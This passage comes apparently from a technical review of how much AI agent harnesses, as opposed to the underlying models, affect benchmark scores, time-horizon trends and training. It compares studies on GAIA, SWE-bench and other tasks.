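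### Which differences in method explain the disagreement

The table compares what went into each result:

| Source | Models and harnesses | Quantity analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, 5 existing harnesses | Average score on each kind of task | Model 58%, harness and interaction 24% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 similar models, 3 versions of a harness | Average score on bug repair | Ratio of harness to model variance (HV/MV) of 7.8 |
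| Gundlach and colleagues | 18 models, mostly specialist harnesses | Accuracy at a given price | Harnesses explain more than models |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | Several models and harnesses on many benchmarks | Average effect across benchmarks | Model effects span 5.2 times the range of harness effects |
| Hardy and colleagues | 54 models, 13 harnesses on HAL | Log-odds of solving each task | Neither clearly larger |
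| *Safety Under Scaffolding* | 6 models, direct use and 3 harnesses | Individual responses | Harness 0.5% |

The range of models explains part of the pattern. Wang and colleagues calculated the HV/MV ratio for all five of their models and again for their three main models. Leaving out the other two raised the ratio from 0.18 to 0.82 on MedTool and from 0.64 to 1.45 on MedMemory, where harnesses then mattered more than models, but barely changed it on MedPlanning and MedWeb. A wider selection of models would probably have lowered Zhang and colleagues' ratio of 7.8 considerably.

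But the harness effect can be small even when the models are similar. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on 36 long tasks in AI research and development. The models ran in Claude Code, in their own developers' harnesses and in OpenCode. No model's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035, and the models stayed in the same order in every setting. Three-attempt averages changed slightly more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi. The effect was small even though Zhang and colleagues' thesis covers long tasks and leading models like these.

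Differences in harness quality are a likely reason. All the harnesses in *Beyond Final Scores* are mature products, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately included one with almost no support. A single weak harness can also make a large difference in the medical data, where removing ZeroClaw would lower the variance of the harness averages on MedMemory by 40%. However, this explanation can become circular if researchers call a harness weak only because it scored badly on the same tasks. Testing harness quality on separate tasks would avoid this, but harnesses that do well on one benchmark often do badly on another.

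Harnesses can look alike in one study and very different in another if only one study controls for cost. Liu and Han found similar solve rates in mature coding harnesses. In a regression that controls for cost, like Gundlach and colleagues', harnesses with equal solve rates would still differ if one used many more tokens. Time limits can have a similar effect, as the comparison of Codex with Terminus 2 shows. The two kinds of result are compatible as long as readers don't treat either one as a measure of both accuracy and value for money.

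The effect of the harness varies with the type of task, even when the models, harnesses and method stay the same. In the medical grid, the harness's main effect ranges from 5% on MedTool to 25% on MedMemory. The reason for this variation is less certain than the variation itself. The harnesses often differed in whether they delivered an answer at all. They also control how much of a long history the model can still see, but this may not explain the variation, because summaries were rare in the main grid.

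None of these differences predicts which model will work well in which harness. On GAIA, switching from HAL's generalist harness to a specialist research harness helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some harnesses may work better with small inference budgets and others with large ones, but they don't have the data to separate that from other explanations. A model might also work well in its developer's own harness because it was trained there, but such pairs don't consistently perform better. Wang and colleagues could sometimes identify the cause from the logs, for example when models called hidden tools by name, but only after running the agents.

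It is also unclear how much of the gap between the HAL and Harbor-Index results comes from the statistical methods and how much from the agents. Running both regressions on the same complete grid would help separate the two. The medical grid has no empty cells and records token use, so it could support that comparison for open-weight models, but it includes none of the leading closed models that most leaderboards are meant to rank.

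## Harness gains across model generations

If a better harness multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor, the trend line moves up but keeps its slope, and a forecaster can correct for the change by measuring that factor once. If the factor grows or shrinks as models get stronger, the slope and doubling time also change, and the forecaster needs to measure the factor on several generations of models.

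### Level and slope

On the logarithmic scale that forecasters use for horizons,

log₂ H_new(t) = log₂ H_old(t) + log₂ k(t)

- H_old(t) is the horizon, in the old harness, of the best model available at date t.
- H_new(t) is the same model's horizon in the new harness.
- k(t) is the factor by which the new harness lengthens the horizon.

Suppose horizons in the old harness double every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year. If k stays at 1.5, horizons in the new harness grow at the same rate. If k falls from 2 to 1.2 over the year, they grow only sixfold, a doubling every 4.6 months. If k rises from 1.2 to 2, they grow almost 17-fold, a doubling every 3.0 months.

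Switching harnesses partway through a series can also distort the slope. If evaluators measured the first model of the year in the old harness and the last in one with k = 1.5, the doubling time between them would appear to be 3.1 months instead of 3.6, even though k was the same for both models.

For percentage scores, a constant gain in log-odds is equivalent to a constant factor. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain from better harnesses appears to have shrunk. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best harnesses would reach 90% almost two years before simple ones, but the top scores with each passed 90% only about two months apart.

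### What a harness gain is worth

If horizons double every d months, a harness that multiplies them by k is worth d·log₂ k months of model progress, so a given harness gain saves less time when models improve faster. A 1.5-fold gain is worth about 2.1 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and about 4.1 months at the seven-month doubling time METR first published.

An older approach converts gains into training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the "compute-equivalent gain" of a technique as C′/C, where C is the training compute of a model that uses the technique and C′ is the training compute a model without it would need to match that model's score. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20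 times as much training compute, so the gain was at least that large.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. But many of them involved fine-tuning, better prompts or choosing among many answers, rather than an agent harness. LATS, the only agent harness with an estimate, matched a more than tenfold increase on HumanEval but used about 80 times as much computation per problem. Davidson and colleagues had too little data to estimate the gains from two other harness methods. They relied on published results and don't have high confidence in any single figure. They also warn that such gains are often limited to one kind of task, while extra training compute helps more generally.

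Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the horizon rises by about 0.45% for each 1% increase in effective compute. By that estimate, a 1.5-fold longer horizon is currently equivalent to roughly 2.5 times as much effective compute. The estimate is uncertain, and it comes from a model that did not predict the growth of 2026.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested harnesses that AI models wrote for GPT-5.4-mini. The model averaged 48.8% accuracy on four benchmarks without a harness and 76.3% across 57 runs with one. With the best harness, it outscored the larger GPT-5.4 without one on every benchmark, though GPT-5.4 might have regained its lead with a harness of its own.

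A harness and a larger model can also produce the same score in different ways. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) distinguishes improving a model's reliability on tasks it can already solve from expanding the range of tasks it can solve. It found that an improved harness could beat a larger model when each had one attempt but lose when each had many. Average gains also hid poor results on hard tasks. A harness that raises the average score as much as two months of model progress may therefore help much less on the tasks where new models improve most.

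### The GAIA test of whether stronger models need less harness

Many people expect k to shrink because stronger models should need less help. Jason Starace, an independent researcher, registered this prediction before collecting data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), published in June. The study ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 GAIA questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions. Each pair of model and harness therefore had 159 runs at Level 1 and 258 at Level 2.

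The first harness was a plain ReAct loop. The second, Planner-Actor-Rater, used separate model calls to plan the work, carry it out and review the answer. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model wrote a complete plan before acting. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst harness. A software error ended 314 runs of the Claude models early. Where a cell has two numbers, the first includes these runs as failures and the second excludes them.

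| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23, 25 | 20, 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7, 13 | 10, 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13, 3 | 14, 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Excluding the interrupted runs, the Claude models follow the prediction at Level 1, where the gap falls steadily from Haiku to Opus. At Level 2, Opus has the largest gap, contrary to the prediction, even though it is the strongest of the three. Starace concludes that the prediction failed and that the gap isn't guaranteed to shrink as models improve.

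However, the evidence that stronger models gain more is weak. The 28-point gap excludes 43 of Opus's 258 Planner-Actor-Rater runs but no ReAct runs. If the error behind these exclusions was more common on harder questions, the remaining runs overstate Planner-Actor-Rater's performance, and the real gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

The tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had the same search tool and text editor. Counting interrupted runs as failures, the Level 2 gap between those two was 20 points for Haiku, 2 for Sonnet and 4 for Opus. Much of Opus's gain over ReAct could therefore have come from the tools. With the tools held fixed, the results fit the original prediction fairly well for the Claude models. Starace also ran every model with reasoning turned off, contrary to the registered plan. A model that normally plans before it answers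 might benefit less from a harness that makes it plan.

### Older and newer models in the same harnesses

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares successive Claude models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The table shows how many points three more elaborate harnesses added to each model's score in mini-SWE-agent:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
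|---|---|---|---|
| Score in mini-SWE-agent, % | 52.8 | 64.9 | 67.6 |
| Gain from SWE-agent | 9.6 | 4.1 | No data |
| Gain from OpenHands | 13.6 | 5.5 | No data |
| Gain from "Tools" | 10.4 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66.4% in OpenHands, slightly more than its successor scored in mini-SWE-agent, so the better harness raised its score about as much as one model generation did. The successor gained less than half as much from the better harness. The gains also shrink in log-odds, from 0.57 to 0.25 for OpenHands, so the decline isn't just due to scores approaching 100%.

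Hu and colleagues then ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 bug-repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 percentage points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 (8 tasks) with Qwen3.7-Max. Among the DeepSeek models, its lead was very small with the oldest, larger with those in the middle, and only 0.6 points with the newest.

The pattern was reversed on ProgramBench, where agents write an entire program that must behave like an existing one. Only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode, which led by 8.8 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the full set of 200 tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine and that developers may have trained their models specifically on it. If so, k depends on both the model's general strength and how well its training covered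 that kind of task. A harness could then keep helping on new kinds of work while its advantage on old benchmarks shrinks.

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of middling strength gain most. An AI model revised a harness's skills (written procedures that the agent can load) after reading records of earlier attempts. These were the results on SWE-bench Verified:

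| Model | Original harness, % | Gain, points | Gain, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 | 0.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.4 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 | 0.14 |

The low gain for the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, depends on the scale. In log-odds, it gained more than every stronger model except Qwen3-235B. The much smaller gains for the Claude models appear on either scale. Lin and colleagues did find that weak models have trouble using a harness. On another benchmark, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its runs and followed it in 14% of those, while Opus 4.6 loaded one in 96% of its runs and followed it in 76% of those.

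A fixed benchmark also leaves less for a harness to improve as models get stronger. Let p be the share of tasks an agent already solves, r the share of its failures that a new harness fixes, and g the share of its successes that the harness breaks. The net gain is

(1 − p)·r − p·g

With r = 20% and g = 5%, an agent that solves half the tasks gains 7.5 points, while one that solves 90% loses 2.5. *TransHarness* (2026) also concludes that a change helps strong agents in mature harnesses only if it breaks few tasks for each one it fixes. The change could help again on harder tasks, where the same model has a lower p.

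In small studies, the apparent trend in harness gains can depend on which models, harnesses and tasks are included. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights in five harnesses on 18 tasks. One harness was nearly unusable for all the small models, so the spread between harnesses appeared to widen as models improved in the other harnesses. Perfect scores on many tasks made the spread appear to shrink at the top of the size range, and including a model from another family made it appear to peak in the middle. Wang and Huang conclude that four sizes can't settle whether the harness effect grows or shrinks.

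### Training a model inside its harness

A model that learns to use tools through reinforcement learning has to practise in some harness. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI engineer Gabriel Chua has acknowledged that the company trains its Codex models with the Codex harness. Such training can build a harness's skills into the model's weights, but it can also make the model depend on that harness.

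*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that skills can move from a harness into a model's weights. The team first built specialized harnesses for spreadsheet work, simulated apps and chemical synthesis. A 9-billion-parameter model then attempted training tasks in a minimal harness, while a second agent checked each response against the specialized harness's guidance and corrected it where necessary. The team then fine-tuned the small model on the corrected runs.

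After training, the model's average success rate in the minimal harness rose from 23.3% to 44.3%. The untrained model reached 41.7% with the special harnesses attached. In a separate comparison, the full method scored 30%, while models trained on a stronger model's own runs, or on runs the second agent had reviewed without the guidance, scored 3 to 15%. The guidance therefore seems to have added to the benefit of the second agent's corrections.

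A harness can hinder a model that has already learned what the harness used to supply. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes a model trained to compare possible criminal charges before choosing one. When reattached, the harness kept showing it similar past cases, many with an obvious but wrong charge, which interfered with the comparison it had learned to make.

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether training also ties a model to its harness. They made three versions each of the prompt, the tools, the tool outputs, the context management and the workflow, which gives 243 possible harnesses. One copy of Qwen3-30B trained only in a basic harness, and another trained in 18 different ones. The table shows their scores on general office and file tasks:

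| Training | Basic harness | Unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No data | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| One harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The two trained copies look equally good in the basic harness, but the one with varied training leads by 10.5 points in the unseen combinations. That gap may exaggerate the practical disadvantage of training in one harness, because some combinations gave the tools meaningless names and added decoys. In Claude Code, a more realistic test, training in one harness still raised the score by 8.5 points, compared with 12.1 for varied training, so much of what the model learned carried over.

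*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Training Qwen3-8B on runs from four harnesses raised its average score in them by less than a point, while scores differed by 7.1 points between harnesses. The model did not improve significantly in an unseen harness. But it solved fewer than 10% of the tasks on average even in its best harness, and it learned from a fixed set of old runs, whereas Bai and colleagues collected new ones during training. The results may therefore be better evidence about this training method than about whether skills can carry over between harnesses.

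Developers treat a model's dependence on its training harness as a problem. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that a model trained in one harness can come to rely on it to decide when to reflect and when to stop, and then plan poorly in a harness that gives no such cues. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training a model in many small harnesses for a similar reason.

Evidence on commercial coding models is mixed. Roo Code's *GPT-5 Codex Works Best When You Strip Your Harness Down* warns that GPT-5 Codex does worse with editing formats other than OpenAI's, but Roo Code makes a rival tool and so has a stake in the matter. Figures from the security company Endor Labs, which Tunguz reports in *Aftermarket Harnesses*, show no advantage for the developer's own harness. GPT-5.5 scored 61.5% in Codex and 87.2% in the independent tool Cursor, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.2% in Claude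 Code and 91.1% in Cursor. A model can be adapted to its developer's harness and still do better in one with more useful features.

### Why credit becomes hard to divide

The Harness-Zero results show how the same improvement can count towards either the harness or the model. Before training, adding the special harnesses raised the score by 18.4 points, which a decomposition would attribute to the harness. After training, the model's score in the minimal harness was 21 points higher than before, which a decomposition would attribute to the model. Yet much of the useful guidance was the same in both cases and came from work on the harness.

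When a model depends on one harness, the choice of test harnesses affects how capable it seems. If evaluators test Bai and colleagues' two trained copies only in the basic harness, the copies seem equally capable. If they include other harnesses, the difference between the copies appears partly as a model effect and partly as an interaction between model and harness. A leaderboard that runs each model only in its developer's harness can't separate the model effect from the interaction.

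Some systems change the weights and the harness together. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a model with 9 billion weights was trained on bug repair while stronger models wrote hints for it and revised its tools. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its average score on three benchmarks from 31.1% to 35.3%. Training with hints raised the score to 38.3% even after the hints were removed, so the weights had retained their benefit. Adding the revised tools raised it to 44.9%, but removing them lowered scores on individual benchmarks by up to 7.7 points. The final score therefore depends on both the weights and the harness, and assigning an exact share to each would be somewhat arbitrary.

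### Will the next model absorb the harness?

Newer models may absorb the work of many harness components, such as those that break a problem into steps, explain an unfamiliar procedure or remind a model to test its work. Developers can teach all of this in training, using successful runs in a good harness as data. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) expects components that compensate for a model's weaknesses to become unnecessary, and gives the example of Pharos, which dropped several parts of an earlier system called Danus. The shrinking gains on bug repair fit this view, as does METR's finding that commercial harnesses added little to time horizons.

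At the current doubling time, a team that spends two months on a harness with k = 1.5 ends up with about the same horizon as a team that waits for newer models. The harness gives a longer-term advantage only if its gain carries over to those models.

But some parts of a harness can't move into the weights. A model needs other software to run its commands, store its files and enforce its permissions. The *Notes* also point out that any task longer than the context window will require some kind of harness. As models improve, people will give them longer tasks, so harnesses may become more elaborate even as the old reminders disappear.

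A model may also have to grow to absorb some of what a harness does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers whether a model may need to be larger to reproduce a harness's search internally than to handle each of the harness's calls separately. On modular arithmetic, however, a model trained to reason at greater length matched and eventually exceeded a shorter-reasoning model with a harness that searched for and checked answers. Absorbing a harness may therefore replace its extra calls with longer reasoning, without making the agent cheaper to run.

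Strong models also still gain from harnesses where they lack specialist knowledge. Ye and colleagues tried their special harnesses on two large models without any training. The average gain was 14 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and only 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already scored 96% on the simulated apps. But on chemical synthesis, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 50% to 66%. A later model could learn this chemistry too, but a harness can supply it without another training run.

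AI-written harnesses strengthen the case that harnesses are a separate source of progress, because improving them takes less human effort. *Self-Harness* (2026) is another example besides Meta-Harness. In it, a fixed model groups its failures by cause, proposes small changes to its own harness and keeps those that pass a test. Such improvements can continue between model releases, and developers can later train the next model on the results.

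This would steepen the trend, rather than only raise it, if stronger models write better harnesses. Lin and colleagues found little sign that they do. They had seven models write harness updates for the same agents, and the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On one benchmark, the smallest writer, Qwen3.5-9B, did better than Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that even small models can capture much of the available gain, and that better writers would add little.

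That experiment covered only prompts, skills and memories. Building an entire harness is harder. *HarnessDev* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test in which models could not reliably produce several essential parts, such as the permission system and the memory. If stronger models learn to build these parts well, k could start to grow with model strength, and horizons would grow faster than a trend measured in a fixed harness predicts.
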